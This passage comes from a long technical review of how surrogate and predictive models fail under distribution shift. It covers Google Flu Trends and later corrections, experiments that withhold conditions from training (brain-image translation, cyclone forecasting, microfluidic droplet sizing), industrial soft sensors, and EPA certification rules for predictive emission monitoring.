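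News coverage may also have changed what people searched for. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that searches by worried but healthy people might push the estimates up in a pandemic. This can't explain the underestimate in 2009, but it could explain the overestimate in 2012–13, when the press covered the outbreak heavily and New York State declared a public health emergency. Google's repair may have made the model more vulnerable to this. It raised the share of the model's queries containing "flu" from 14% to 72%, and healthy people who have just read about an outbreak are more likely to search for "flu" than for "pnumonia" (a misspelling that the original model included). Running the original model through 2012–13 would have tested this, but Google had stopped publishing that model's estimates in 2009.

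News coverage is a poor explanation for estimates that were too high for two years, including quiet periods. Changes to the search engine fit that pattern better. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could increase searches about influenza without any increase in illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This is only a correlation, and Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check which had changed.

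Judging by the timing, I think two things went wrong after 2011: a lasting overestimate and a much larger one in a single winter.

Search-engine changes are the more plausible explanation for the lasting error, and news coverage for the larger one, but the data are not enough to confirm either. In 2009 the season, the virus, the age of the patients and the news all changed at once, and every region went through the same changes, so the nine or ten regions are not independent tests. The pandemic shows that a model with a correlation of 0.97 on held-out data can miss an outbreak, but we cannot tell from one event how often this will happen or what caused it.

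The official figures used as the reference may have shifted too. They count doctor visits rather than infections, and Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first wave than in the second. The same amount of influenza could therefore produce different values of the target quantity, and no list of queries would prevent this relation shift.

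### Correcting the estimates with official reports

Doornik (2010), in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, proposed a simple repair, which uses the searches only to estimate the change since the last official report:

corrected estimate = official figure two weeks ago + (search estimate now − search estimate two weeks ago)

If the official figure two weeks ago was 3.0%, and the search estimate has since risen from 1.5% to 1.8%, the corrected estimate is 3.3%. Any constant error in the search estimate cancels out. Doornik applied this correction to log-odds instead of percentages, and reduced the original model's error between October 2008 and June 2009 from 0.62 to 0.38 percentage points. But a forecast using only past official figures and the calendar had an error of 0.41.

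*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents ARGO, a model that is refitted every week to the previous two years of data. It uses past official figures and about 100 queries, and drops the queries that add nothing. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error divided by the error of repeating last week's official figure.

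| Method | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | March 2009 to July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.77 | 4.45 | 2.22 |
| Last three official figures | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Both combined | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Over the whole period, Google's estimates were less accurate than using last week's official figure as the estimate, but ARGO's were much more accurate, so searches do contain useful information. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, likewise found that adding Google's estimates to past official figures cut the average error by 16% to 53%. However, Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after the failures were known and tested it on past data.

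ARGO still underestimated influenza in the week the pandemic first appeared in the official figures. The error was corrected a week later when ARGO gave the searches more weight, which it could do only because a new official report had arrived.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) is the strongest defence of Google's system. Kandula and Shaman corrected its estimates with the official figures available at the time, which reduced the mean squared error by 44% over four seasons. Their table shows a reduction of 89% in 2012–13, which lowers the typical error from 2.4 percentage points to 0.8, though their abstract gives the reduction as 80%. They conclude that this correction could have prevented the extreme failures.

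Their tables also show the limits of the correction. In 2012–13, the corrected estimates did slightly worse than a forecast from official figures alone, which had a typical error of 0.7. Kandula and Shaman also say that the corrected estimates are more accurate than the CDC's first release for the same week, but this seems to be a mistake. In the other four seasons, the typical error was about 0.46 for the corrected estimates and 0.37 for the first release. The corrected estimates did beat a one-week forecast from official figures, which had a typical error of 0.55. Users get an estimate about a week earlier, but it is less accurate than the first release.

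A surrogate corrected in this way depends on the slow measurement it was meant to precede, so it can't replace the CDC's network of clinics and offers little to a country without one. In some earlier years, the CDC published no summer figures, so the model could not have been corrected during a pandemic in one of those summers. Olson and colleagues add that New York City's emergency departments already reported with a delay of about one day, so a search-based estimate would have saved no time there.

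### COVID-19 and current use

Google stopped publishing its influenza estimates in 2015 and gave researchers access to search data instead. By then its own team had added past official figures to the model (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015, *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*).

COVID-19 had no past seasons to fit a model to, so in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* (2021), Lampos and a different team chose queries from lists of known symptoms. They also tried to subtract the searches that news coverage had caused. Their curves ran about 17 days ahead of confirmed cases and 22 days ahead of deaths. Part of that lead probably arose because tests were scarce in early 2020, which delayed the official counts.

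*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding web search data improved forecasts based on past case counts in the United States. Searches about loss of smell and taste improved the forecasts and seemed particularly helpful when cases were rising, which is when forecasts from past counts tend to lag.

Forecasters now mostly use search data to supplement official figures. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes an early example, an influenza forecasting system that used Google's estimates only for the latest few weeks, when official figures were missing or likely to change. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based estimates, corrected with official data, had no large errors in the severe seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

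## Experiments that withhold a condition from training

Too much changed at once in the 2009 pandemic for anyone to trace the failure of Google's model to one cause. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the gap in the training data themselves:

1. Choose a condition, such as one disease, device or operating regime, and remove every case of it from the data.
2. Fit the model on the remaining cases.
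3. Test it on the removed cases, which already have reference values.
4. Fit a second model with some of the removed cases put back, and test both models on the others.

The fourth step separates the error caused by leaving a condition out of training from the error caused by the condition being harder to measure. Suppose a kidney equation fitted without transplant patients has an average error of 12 ml/min in those patients and 6 in everyone else. If an equation fitted with some transplant patients still has an error of 10 in the remaining transplant patients, their absence from the fitting data explains only 2 of the extra 6 ml/min. The other 4 arise because kidney function is harder to estimate in transplant patients.

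Field records rarely allow a comparison between models that differ only in whether their training data included a condition. When FloTrac's maker added septic patients to its database, for example, it also changed the equation. A withholding experiment tests both models on the same cases, with the same instrument and reference method.

The design also has limits. Removing cases shrinks the training data, so a careful experimenter also trains a model with the same number of cases removed at random. The withheld cases usually come from the same hospital or laboratory as the rest, which makes the test easier than using the surrogate at a new site. Researchers can only withhold a condition they already know about.

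### Erased and invented tumours

A magnetic resonance scanner can produce several kinds of image of the same brain, including two called Flair and T1, which show tissues with different contrast. A model that estimates the T1 image from the Flair image could save a scan. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested what happens to such a model when the share of tumours in its training images changes. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They compared three kinds of model:

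- The *L1 model* minimises the average difference in brightness between the estimated and true T1 images, pixel by pixel.
- The *CondGAN* replaces that comparison with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real pairs of Flair and T1 images from pairs with an estimated T1 image. Training rewards the first network when the discriminator gets this wrong.
- The *CycleGAN* needs no matching pairs. Its discriminator looks only at T1 images, and another network turns each estimate back into a Flair image, which should match the original.

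Cohen and colleagues trained each kind of model 11 times, with the share of T1 images containing tumours ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. An automatic classifier then judged whether each translated test image showed a tumour.

The classifier found tumours in more of the translated images when more of the CycleGAN's T1 training images contained them. The model erased tumours from the scans of people who had them when none of the T1 training images contained a tumour, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when all of them did.

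The training objective explains why the model leaves tumours out. If no real T1 image contains a tumour, the discriminator can identify any translated image with a tumour as an estimate, so the model scores better by omitting it. Translating the estimate back into a Flair image may not expose the omission, because Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that a CycleGAN can encode the missing information elsewhere in the image and use it to reconstruct the original.

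The L1 model was the most stable. It failed clearly only when its training data contained no tumours, and then it could not translate them. Training only on slices with tumours did little harm. The model could still translate healthy brains, probably because every slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue. Removing all cases with a certain label therefore does not always remove the condition from the inputs, so experimenters need to check what the removed cases have in common with the rest.

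The evidence has weaknesses. The images were synthetic, the classifier was right only 80% of the time, and Cohen and colleagues call their example of the two extremes a caricature. But all the versions translated the same 300 slices, so the steady trend across 11 training mixtures is hard to attribute to the test cases. The classifier also missed some of the damage, since tumours visibly shrank or grew even in images it labelled correctly for every version. Newer image models may behave differently, but training that rewards a model for resembling a collection of images also rewards it for copying that collection's mix of diseases. Cohen and colleagues advise against using the translated images for diagnosis.

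### Stronger storms and storms in other oceans

A withheld condition can be a new category, as a tumour is for a model trained on healthy brains, or a more extreme value of something familiar. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested the second kind with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. Forecasting differs from estimating a present quantity, but the experiment works the same way.

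Researchers trained 25 versions of a neural network on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Some versions used all the data. For the others, the researchers removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested the models on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

When trained without strong storms from any region, the network did not extrapolate from weak storms and could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues report more promising results when only one ocean's strong storms were missing, because the network could apply what it had learned from strong storms in another region. This makes physical sense, since air and water obey the same laws in both oceans. Weak storms alone may not provide enough information to learn how strong ones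 behave.

According to the preprint of the same title (2024), all the versions forecast global weather about equally well. Strong cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe for a few days a year, so a model can fail completely to forecast them and still score well on average over all weather.

An event that breaks one region's record can still resemble events elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this transfer between regions for Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024.

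*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the evaluation did not withhold strong storms from training, so it cannot show whether the models would forecast accurately for a storm stronger than any in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that physics-based models still forecast records better.

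### Droplets from new chips, chemicals and laboratories

The largest set of withheld conditions here comes from microfluidics, where researchers make tiny droplets or particles by mixing liquids in narrow channels. Droplet size depends on the channels, the flow rates and the chemicals. Measuring it requires running the experiment, so laboratories fit models that estimate it from these settings.

Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?*, tested learned surrogate models on six public tables of earlier measurements. Zhang did no new laboratory work, but hid rows of the tables from the models and then revealed them as though a laboratory had just measured them. Zhang is an independent researcher, and the preprint, dated 26 October 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

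Zhang first rebuilt a published model of droplet diameter and tested it on random splits of its 868-row table. The mean absolute error was 5.3% of the true diameter, and it rose to 11.0% on 64 rows from four other publications. (This is a different measure from the percentage error in the cardiac output studies.) Intervals that should have contained 90% of the true values contained 91% in the random splits but only 55% in the rows from other publications.

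The random splits were easy because 99.5% of the chip geometries in the test rows also occurred in the training rows. When Zhang withheld whole geometries, the error rose to 11.7%, close to the figure for the outside publications. The model's developers could therefore have anticipated the doubling from their own table. The close match may be partly luck, since the error ranged from 8% to 19% across the four publications. Calibrating the intervals on withheld geometries raised their coverage of the outside data to 85%, but increased their average width from 34 to 90 micrometres, which is more than the 86-micrometre diameter of the median single droplet in the table.

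In nine stricter tests, Zhang withheld the true sizes for an entire group before any analysis and revealed them only after finalizing the predictions. The table compares the error on each withheld group with the cross-validation error on the remaining data.

| What Zhang withheld | Rows | Error in development | Error on withheld group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surfactant, Triton X-100 | 87 | 7.9% | 19.8% | 2.5 |
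| Second laboratory making liposomes | 57 | 39.4% | 240.4% | 6.1 |
| One family of fluids (first droplet table) | 40 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 1.3 |
| Second device (first droplet table) | 200 | 21.8% | 109.8% | 5.0 |
| One pair of fluids (second droplet table) | 164 | 13.6% | 25.3% | 1.9 |
| Second device (second droplet table) | 109 | 13.6% | 67.5% | 5.0 |
| One lipid in nanoparticles | 32 | 40.9% | 32.6% | 0.8 |
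| One source publication on nanoparticles | 16 | 40.9% | 35.3% | 0.9 |
| Nanoparticles made by other methods | 348 | 40.9% | 25.4% | 0.6 |

Zhang calculated the 7.9% for Triton X-100 after revealing the results, but the model had also missed the target of 11.4% set in advance.

The worst result was partly due to a modelling mistake. The model predicted negative diameters for 22 of the second laboratory's 57 liposome samples. Refitting it to the logarithm of size cut the error to 43%, still about 2.5 times the refitted model's development error. All of the second laboratory's samples also contained a salt solution that the first laboratory had used in only 15 of 246, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the solution. In the droplet tables, the data for both second devices likewise involved fluids that were missing from the training data.

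Before testing the last three tables, Zhang predicted that unseen fluids, devices and laboratories would multiply the error by 2.2 to 3.0. None of the ratios fell in that range. The nanoparticle ratios are below 1 largely because the development error was already very high. That table combines measurements from many publications, so cross-validation within it already involved predicting across laboratories. Even with a ratio below 1, an error of 33% is poor for most purposes.

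These ratios also don't separate the effect of withholding a group from how hard that group is to predict, because Zhang compares a withheld group with other groups. A model fitted with some rows from the second device might still have done badly on it.

Some results on withheld conditions depend on the form of the model. One dataset contains both single droplets and double ones, in which one droplet encloses another. A tree-based model had an error of 6.7% on random splits. Trained only on single droplets, it had an error of 22% on double ones. Trained only on double droplets, it had an error of 69% on single ones. Most of these single droplets were smaller, relative to the channel, than any in the training data. The model builds its estimates from training values, so they could not go that low. A simple neural network has no such limit, but its error on the same test was about 3,600%.

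### Warnings from the inputs alone

A common way to judge which estimates to distrust before taking any reference measurements is to check how far each new case lies from the nearest training cases. Zhang tried this on the 64 outside rows and kept the 26 closest to the training data. The model was within 10 micrometres of the truth for 92% of those, compared with 59% of all 64.

The check kept every row from two publications and none from the other two, so this result doesn't show that it can pick out reliable cases within a publication. Distance did not reliably predict relative error within a publication either. Greater distance went with larger relative error in one publication (a correlation of 0.79) and smaller relative error in two others (−0.27 and −0.49). Channel size alone ranked the errors better than any of the distance measures.

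In the Triton X-100 test, a check on the range of each input flagged none of the 87 rows, because all of them lay inside the training ranges. But the surfactant had changed the relation between the recorded inputs and the droplet size. When Zhang withheld each of six chemistries in turn, selecting estimates by distance lowered the share within 10 micrometres from 51% to 42%. Zhang concludes that no statistic calculated from the inputs alone can certify an individual case, which fits the impossibility results described earlier.

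Weighting the old residuals to match the new inputs did not fix the prediction intervals either. For the outside publications, every weighted interval was infinitely wide. For the withheld chemistries, weighting raised coverage from 53% to 85%, but a third of the intervals were infinite, and the finite ones contained the true value only 66% of the time.

Input-based measures can still be useful for comparing groups. Using 108,230 mammograms from 21,729 patients, researchers trained models to classify breast density on images from one of four scanner types at a time, then tested them on the other types. The models performed worse on scanners whose images were further from the training images, as measured by the network's internal features. The confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues also tracked performance.

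This agrees with Zhang's finding that distance could be used to distinguish some publications. A hospital could use such a measure to decide which scanner to check first, but not which woman's result is wrong. The hospital would also need labelled images from several scanners to learn how much performance falls with distance, and four scanner categories in one dataset are a small basis for that. A large distance is a reason to take reference measurements, but a small distance is weaker evidence of safety, as the Triton X-100 test shows.

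### What 20 new measurements can repair

Zhang also tested how quickly a few reference measurements can repair a model by withholding each of 107 groups from the six tables in turn, then giving the model up to 20 rows of the missing group. The most successful method started from the old model's estimate and fitted small corrections to it, keeping the old rows in the fit at a tenth of their usual weight.

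Zhang counted a model as usable if its error on the group's remaining rows was at most 1.25 times its development error. The last column of the table shows how many new measurements were enough to make the model usable for about 90% of the groups.

| What differed in the withheld group | Groups | Usable within 20 measurements | Enough for about 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33 | 94% | 5 |
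| Composition | 11 | 91% | 5 |
| Laboratory or publication | 29 | 90% | 11 |
| Device | 30 | 40% | More than 20 |
| All, including four other groups | 107 | 76% | More than 20 |

The 94% for chemistry depends on a lenient reading of Zhang's protocol, under which no model should get credit for an error smaller than the natural variation between repeated measurements at identical settings. Zhang did not apply this rule in these results. Applying it disqualifies 22 chemistry groups, which lowers the share from 94% to 27% for chemistry and from 76% to 55% overall. The strict figures are also uncertain, because the estimates of natural variation for the two tables concerned come from only three and four sets of repeated measurements.

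Devices may well be harder to adapt to than chemistry, but a much stricter error limit for devices also skews the comparison. The typical development error was 25.6% for the chemistry groups, so a model counted as usable with an error of up to 32%. For the groups defined by chip geometry, which make up many of the device groups, the typical error was 5.4% and the limit was below 7%. In many of the other groups, a single measurement was enough to meet the limit because the old model was already close to it.

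In the Triton X-100 group, two new measurements reduced the typical error from 19.9% to 8.9%, and 20 reduced it to 4.2%. But in the second liposome laboratory, adding up to 20 measurements gave no reliable improvement.

Even two measurements were more informative than the inputs. If the two residuals were similar, the model had a consistent bias that was easy to correct. Zhang divided the average of the two residuals (on a logarithmic scale) by their standard deviation, and this ratio correlated at 0.80 with the improvement from adapting the model. Two measures calculated from the inputs alone had correlations close to zero with that improvement.

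Knowing the type of shift also helped in planning how many measurements to take. Zhang set a measurement budget for each type using four tables and applied it to a fifth table. Among the groups that could be repaired, these budgets wasted an average of about 5 measurements, compared with 18 if the laboratory always took 20.

### Does the best model stay the best?

A developer choosing between models may not need to know how large their errors will be in a new setting, as long as the models' ranking stays the same. Models that score better on data like their training data also tend to score better on data from elsewhere, a finding machine-learning researchers call *accuracy on the line*. If this holds for a surrogate, random splits can identify the best candidate even though they underestimate its error.

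Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo object that the benchmarks behind this finding are often badly specified. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains their argument with chest X-rays. In one dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Relying more on the tube raises a model's score on this dataset but lowers its score on patients who have not yet been treated, because the model can miss their collapsed lungs.

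Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that a benchmark cannot test whether models resist such misleading cues if using every pattern in the training data also helps on the new data. They found this weakness in many datasets from the widely used DomainBed and WILDS collections. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks where accuracy in the training setting does not predict accuracy in the new one.

Their argument limits what researchers can conclude from accuracy on the line, but it does not show that the pattern is rare in practice. If researchers choose only benchmarks where the pattern fails, they cannot use the results to estimate how often it fails in hospitals or factories. A developer needs to check whether the data contain something like the chest tube, which requires knowing how the records were made.

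Zhang's results support the critics in one field. On random splits of the surfactant table, a Gaussian process was the best of six models, with an error of 3.7%, and a random forest was fourth, with 5.3%. When Zhang withheld whole chemistries, the random forest was the best, with 9.1%, and the Gaussian process had an error of 16.6%. In six of the locked tests on the later tables, the rank correlation between the models' order on random splits and their order on withheld data ranged from −0.77 to 0.37, though correlations based on only six models are imprecise. All six models also did fairly well on the random splits of the surfactant table, so the small differences between them are a poor test of a trend that may appear across a much wider range of quality. Still, choosing the best model on those random splits would have given almost twice the lowest available error on a new chemistry.

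### How rarely developers test elsewhere

Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published between 2010 and 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned external validation or an external dataset. The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it would have missed tests described only in the main text, and it could have counted articles that used the terms without doing a test. Such articles have become more numerous, with 232 of the 239 appearing in the last five years of the period.

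Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, examined the full text of 264 studies of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease from brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. Only 20 (7.6%) had tested the model on a different cohort, site or dataset. Among studies that reported accuracy, the median was 95.3%. According to figures the review cites, specialists' diagnoses are right about 80% to 84% of the time, so a model that closely matches recorded diagnoses may not detect the disease equally well.

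Ten within-study comparisons included both internal and external performance, and external performance was worse in eight. Pinto Neto and Pinho mostly selected frequently cited studies, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also counted leaving one whole dataset out of training as external validation, which developers who already have two datasets can do without new patients.

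## Industrial soft sensors and emission models: repeated checks at each site

Few developers of medical models test them at a second site. In factories and power stations, engineers often fit a model to one plant and use it only there. Their main difficulty is that the plant itself changes, so a model that was accurate in January may be wrong by June.

### Why soft sensors decay

A *soft sensor* (short for "software sensor") is a model that estimates a quantity a plant would otherwise have to measure in a laboratory. Brunner, Siegl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, review their use in fermentation. Staff can measure the concentration of cells in a tank by taking a sample, but the result often comes too late to correct the process. A soft sensor estimates the concentration continuously from signals the plant already records, such as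 temperature, acidity, stirrer speed and the carbon dioxide in the exhaust gas. In its simplest form, it is a weighted sum of these signals, with weights fitted to past laboratory results. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, trace the idea to work on process control in 1972. Oil companies now use soft sensors to estimate the composition of crude oil, and drug makers use them to monitor product quality.

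Cao and colleagues note that many of these models assume that data have the same distribution in training and in use, and that this is often false. One reason is that raw materials change. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, study a thickener, a tank in which crushed rock settles out of water. The soft sensor estimates the concentration of the sludge at the bottom. If the mine starts digging a different ore, the solids may settle at a different speed, and the same readings then correspond to a different concentration. This is relation shift, unless one of the model's inputs describes the ore.

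Faulty instruments have a similar effect. If the model adds 0.5 units for every degree and a thermometer drifts until it reads 3 degrees too high, the estimate is 1.5 units too high although nothing in the tank has changed. Brunner and colleagues consider tolerance to such faults the greatest unsolved problem in the field. One remedy is a second soft sensor that uses the other instruments to estimate what the thermometer should read. A large gap between this estimate and the actual reading suggests a fault, and the estimate can replace the reading. But a gap can also appear when the thermometer is right and the process has changed.

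Many processes also pass through phases. Microbes may first use up the sugar in the tank and then live on sugar that staff feed in, and the relation between the signals and the cell concentration can differ greatly between the two. Engineers can fit a simpler model to each phase, but the software must then recognise when each phase ends, for example from a peak in carbon dioxide as the sugar runs out. Models that use elapsed time as an input also err when a batch grows unusually slowly, because they give the estimate for a later stage than the batch has reached.

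Plants therefore refit their soft sensors, much as they recalibrate ordinary instruments. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) distinguishes refitting on a schedule, such as daily or weekly, from refitting in response to a trigger, such as a lasting rise in the residuals. Residuals are the better trigger because they respond to relation shift, which comparing new inputs with old ones does not detect, but they require regular laboratory results.

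Zong and colleagues say that refitting can take hours or days of sampling, analysis and retraining, and that altering a validated model invalidates its certification. They propose leaving the model alone and adding a limited correction to its output. A large language model uses the maintenance records to infer what has probably changed, for example whether a sensor has drifted or the load has risen. Later laboratory results update that inference, and the correction shrinks to zero when the evidence is weak. In tests on a thickener and on a public penicillin dataset, this method reduced the mean absolute error by more than 20% under the larger shifts. It may not solve the certification problem, since operators would act on the corrected output, which nobody has certified.

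### Performance Specification 16

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows some plants to report emissions from a model instead of a gas analyser. It calls such a model, with its sensors and software, a *predictive emission monitoring system*. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out the tests for systems installed after 24 April 2009 under certain federal air rules:

1. The owner lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, and gives a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges form the *operating envelope*. Estimates made outside it do not count as evidence of compliance.
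2. The owner finishes fitting the model before the certification test begins.
3. Testers measure the emissions by the reference method at a low load (at most half the maximum), a middle load and a high load (at least 80%). They make three runs at each load if the model only has to report excess emissions, and nine at each if it has to show continual compliance with a limit. A run normally lasts at least 21 minutes.
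4. They calculate the *relative accuracy*, which must be within a limit that depends on the concentration.
5. For continual compliance, they also test the model for bias, compare the variance of its estimates with that of the reference values, and check that the two correlate at 0.8 or more across all loads.
6. Once the system is in use, it must check every input sensor at least daily, for instance by comparing duplicate sensors.
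7. In each quarter, testers compare the model with a portable analyser or the reference method in at least three half-hour runs. Once a year they replace this audit with at least nine reference runs at the normal load.

Relative accuracy combines the average error with the uncertainty about that average:

relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + confidence term) / reference mean

confidence term = t × standard deviation of the differences / √n

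Here n is the number of runs and t comes from a standard table. Suppose testers make nine runs at the middle load, which gives a t of 2.306. The mean difference is 4 parts per million (ppm), the standard deviation is 3 ppm and the reference mean is 50 ppm.

- Confidence term: 2.306 × 3 / √9 = 2.3 ppm
- Relative accuracy: (4 + 2.3) / 50 = 12.6%

EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023), which corrects an error in the published criteria, gives a relative accuracy limit of 20% for concentrations between 10 and 100 ppm, so this model passes. Above 100 ppm the limit is 10%, and the same result would fail. Below 10 ppm, the mean difference must not exceed 2 ppm.

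The model fails the bias test, however, because the mean difference of 4 is larger than the confidence term of 2.3. If the model is used for continual compliance, the owner must multiply its later estimates by a correction factor. If the model averaged 46 ppm when the reference method averaged 50 ppm, a factor of 50/46 = 1.087 would remove the difference.

A low relative accuracy figure shows that a model is right on average, but its single readings can still be far off. Suppose a model has no mean difference but a standard deviation of 12 ppm. At a yearly audit with nine runs, its confidence term would be 9.2 ppm and its relative accuracy 18.4%, so it would pass. Its percentage error, by the formula used for cardiac output monitors, would be 47%. The additional statistical tests might have caught this scatter, but the yearly audit does not include them. Such a model may be acceptable to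 a regulator who wants the year's total emissions, but not to one who wants to detect a short period of high emissions.

The rule is also easier for clean plants to pass. If average emissions are less than half the legal limit, the limit replaces the reference mean in the formula. With a limit of 150 ppm, the relative accuracy in the first example becomes 6.3 / 150 = 4.2%. This makes sense for deciding whether the plant complies, since an error of 6 ppm hardly matters when emissions are 100 ppm below the limit. However, the lower percentage doesn't mean the model is more accurate.

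A model must go through the full certification again if it fails an audit or if its plant changes in a way that could significantly affect emissions, for example through an ageing turbine, a modified process or new emission controls. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. In EPA's example, an owner who wants to run a unit at 50–100% of its range, after certification at 80–100%, must test the model again over the wider range. A plant may also burn only fuels that the fitting data covered or that testers evaluated separately, so a power station whose model covered only gas could not switch to oil and keep reporting the model's figures.

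The repeated checks cover fewer loads than the first one. EPA confirms that the quarterly audit does not have to include three loads, and the yearly one takes place at the normal load. If a worn part affects emissions only at low load, the model could give wrong estimates there for years and still pass every audit. Recertification would expose the error, but someone first has to notice the change. After a year without failures, the owner may also replace the quarterly audits with a single mid-year audit.

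### An engine model under forced faults

Audits at normal load don't show how a model behaves when the plant malfunctions. Southern Research Institute's *ANR Pipeline Company Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2000) describes an EPA-sponsored test in which malfunctions were deliberately caused on a 6,000-horsepower gas engine that drives pipeline compressors in the American Midwest. The model derives a baseline from the engine's speed and torque, then adjusts it for fuel efficiency, ignition timing, and the temperature and pressure of the air entering the engine. ANR, the pipeline company, had spent about three weeks fitting the model to this engine and had deliberately forced the engine to run abnormally for part of that time. The off-normal tests therefore did not check the model on an unfamiliar condition.

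In 12 runs under normal conditions, relative accuracy was 11.1% for nitrogen oxides, 6.8% for carbon monoxide and 3.9% for carbon dioxide. All three were well within the testers' 20% limit, but the nitrogen oxide figure would slightly exceed the 10% limit that Performance Specification 16 now sets for such high concentrations.

For unburned hydrocarbons, relative accuracy was 34.2%, probably because of errors in the labels, which were measurements by ANR's own contractor. When that contractor and the verification team measured the same exhaust together, the contractor's hydrocarbon figures were 79% higher. Southern Research Institute found that the contractor had departed from the reference method in several ways, such as cooling the gas before analysis, but never identified the exact cause of the difference. The contractor's nitrogen oxide figures were about 11% lower than the team's, which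 is close to the model's own error. A plant that always hired the same contractor might never have discovered either problem.

The testers then made 24 runs, each with one engine variable set above or below normal, at three combinations of speed and torque. The table shows the results for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that responded most.

| What the testers changed | Measured nitrogen oxides | The model's estimates |
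|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | About 40% higher at low pressure than at high | Off by 19% on average at one extreme and 5% at the other |
| Air temperature | About 10% higher at low temperature than at high | Did not respond; off by 11% on average at low temperature |
| Efficiency | 42% higher at low efficiency than at high | 8–23% too low at low efficiency, 3–30% too high at high efficiency |
| Ignition timing | About 1 gram per horsepower-hour higher at the high setting | Rose by only 0.04–0.14 grams; 14%, 23% and 24% too low at the high setting |

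The text is inconsistent about whether the 19% error occurred at extremely high or extremely low air pressure, but the error is attributed to low pressure in the summary. Carbon monoxide estimates stayed within about 15% of the measured values, and carbon dioxide estimates within about 5%.

In the efficiency and timing results, the model's estimates changed in the right direction but by too little, so they were too low when emissions were unusually high. A cuffless blood pressure device that shows only part of each change has the same pattern. Southern Research Institute endorses ANR's claim that the model is conservative, meaning that it overstates nitrogen oxides when it cannot track them, but the 24% underestimate at high ignition timing contradicts that claim.

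The claim fits a different set of tests better. In 20 further runs, the testers falsified the signals from one or two of the engine's sensors without altering the engine itself. The engine had duplicate sensors for air temperature and pressure, and when the two disagreed, the model used whichever reading gave the higher estimate. But the engine's controller also received the false signals. When a temperature sensor read too high, the controller increased the cooling, so the air became colder and the real emissions fell, but the estimate did not. In one test with two falsified sensors, the estimate was more than three times the measured value, and the testers had to stop because the engine was close to shutting down. A faulty input can therefore change how the plant runs as well as the estimate, and replaying old data with artificial errors would not reveal the change in the plant.

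Duplicate sensors also help operators find the cause of an alarm. If only one of the pair reads out of range, that sensor has probably failed, and if both do, the fault is probably in the engine. With a single sensor, operators can't tell from the alarm which has happened.

Southern Research Institute's *Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2001), a guideline drawn from this test, says that the model must be fitted to each engine separately and that the measurements for this can be expensive. It recommends some tests with the engine running abnormally, but says they are not meant to establish the model's accuracy under those conditions. Twenty-four runs on one engine cannot establish that accuracy for other engines either, but they do show that passing at normal load does not guarantee accuracy during a fault.

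### Leverage and the applicability domain

The operating envelope in Performance Specification 16 treats each input separately. Chemists usually define the applicability domain of a model with a measure that considers the inputs together, called *leverage*:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table of the training inputs, with one row for each case and a column of ones for the constant term, and x is the corresponding row for the new case. With a single input, the formula reduces to:

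h = 1/n + (new value − training mean)² / sum of squared deviations in the training data

Leverage is lowest at the centre of the training data and rises with the square of the distance from it. Its average over the training cases is p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of cases. Users usually treat an estimate as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds three times that average, 3p/n.

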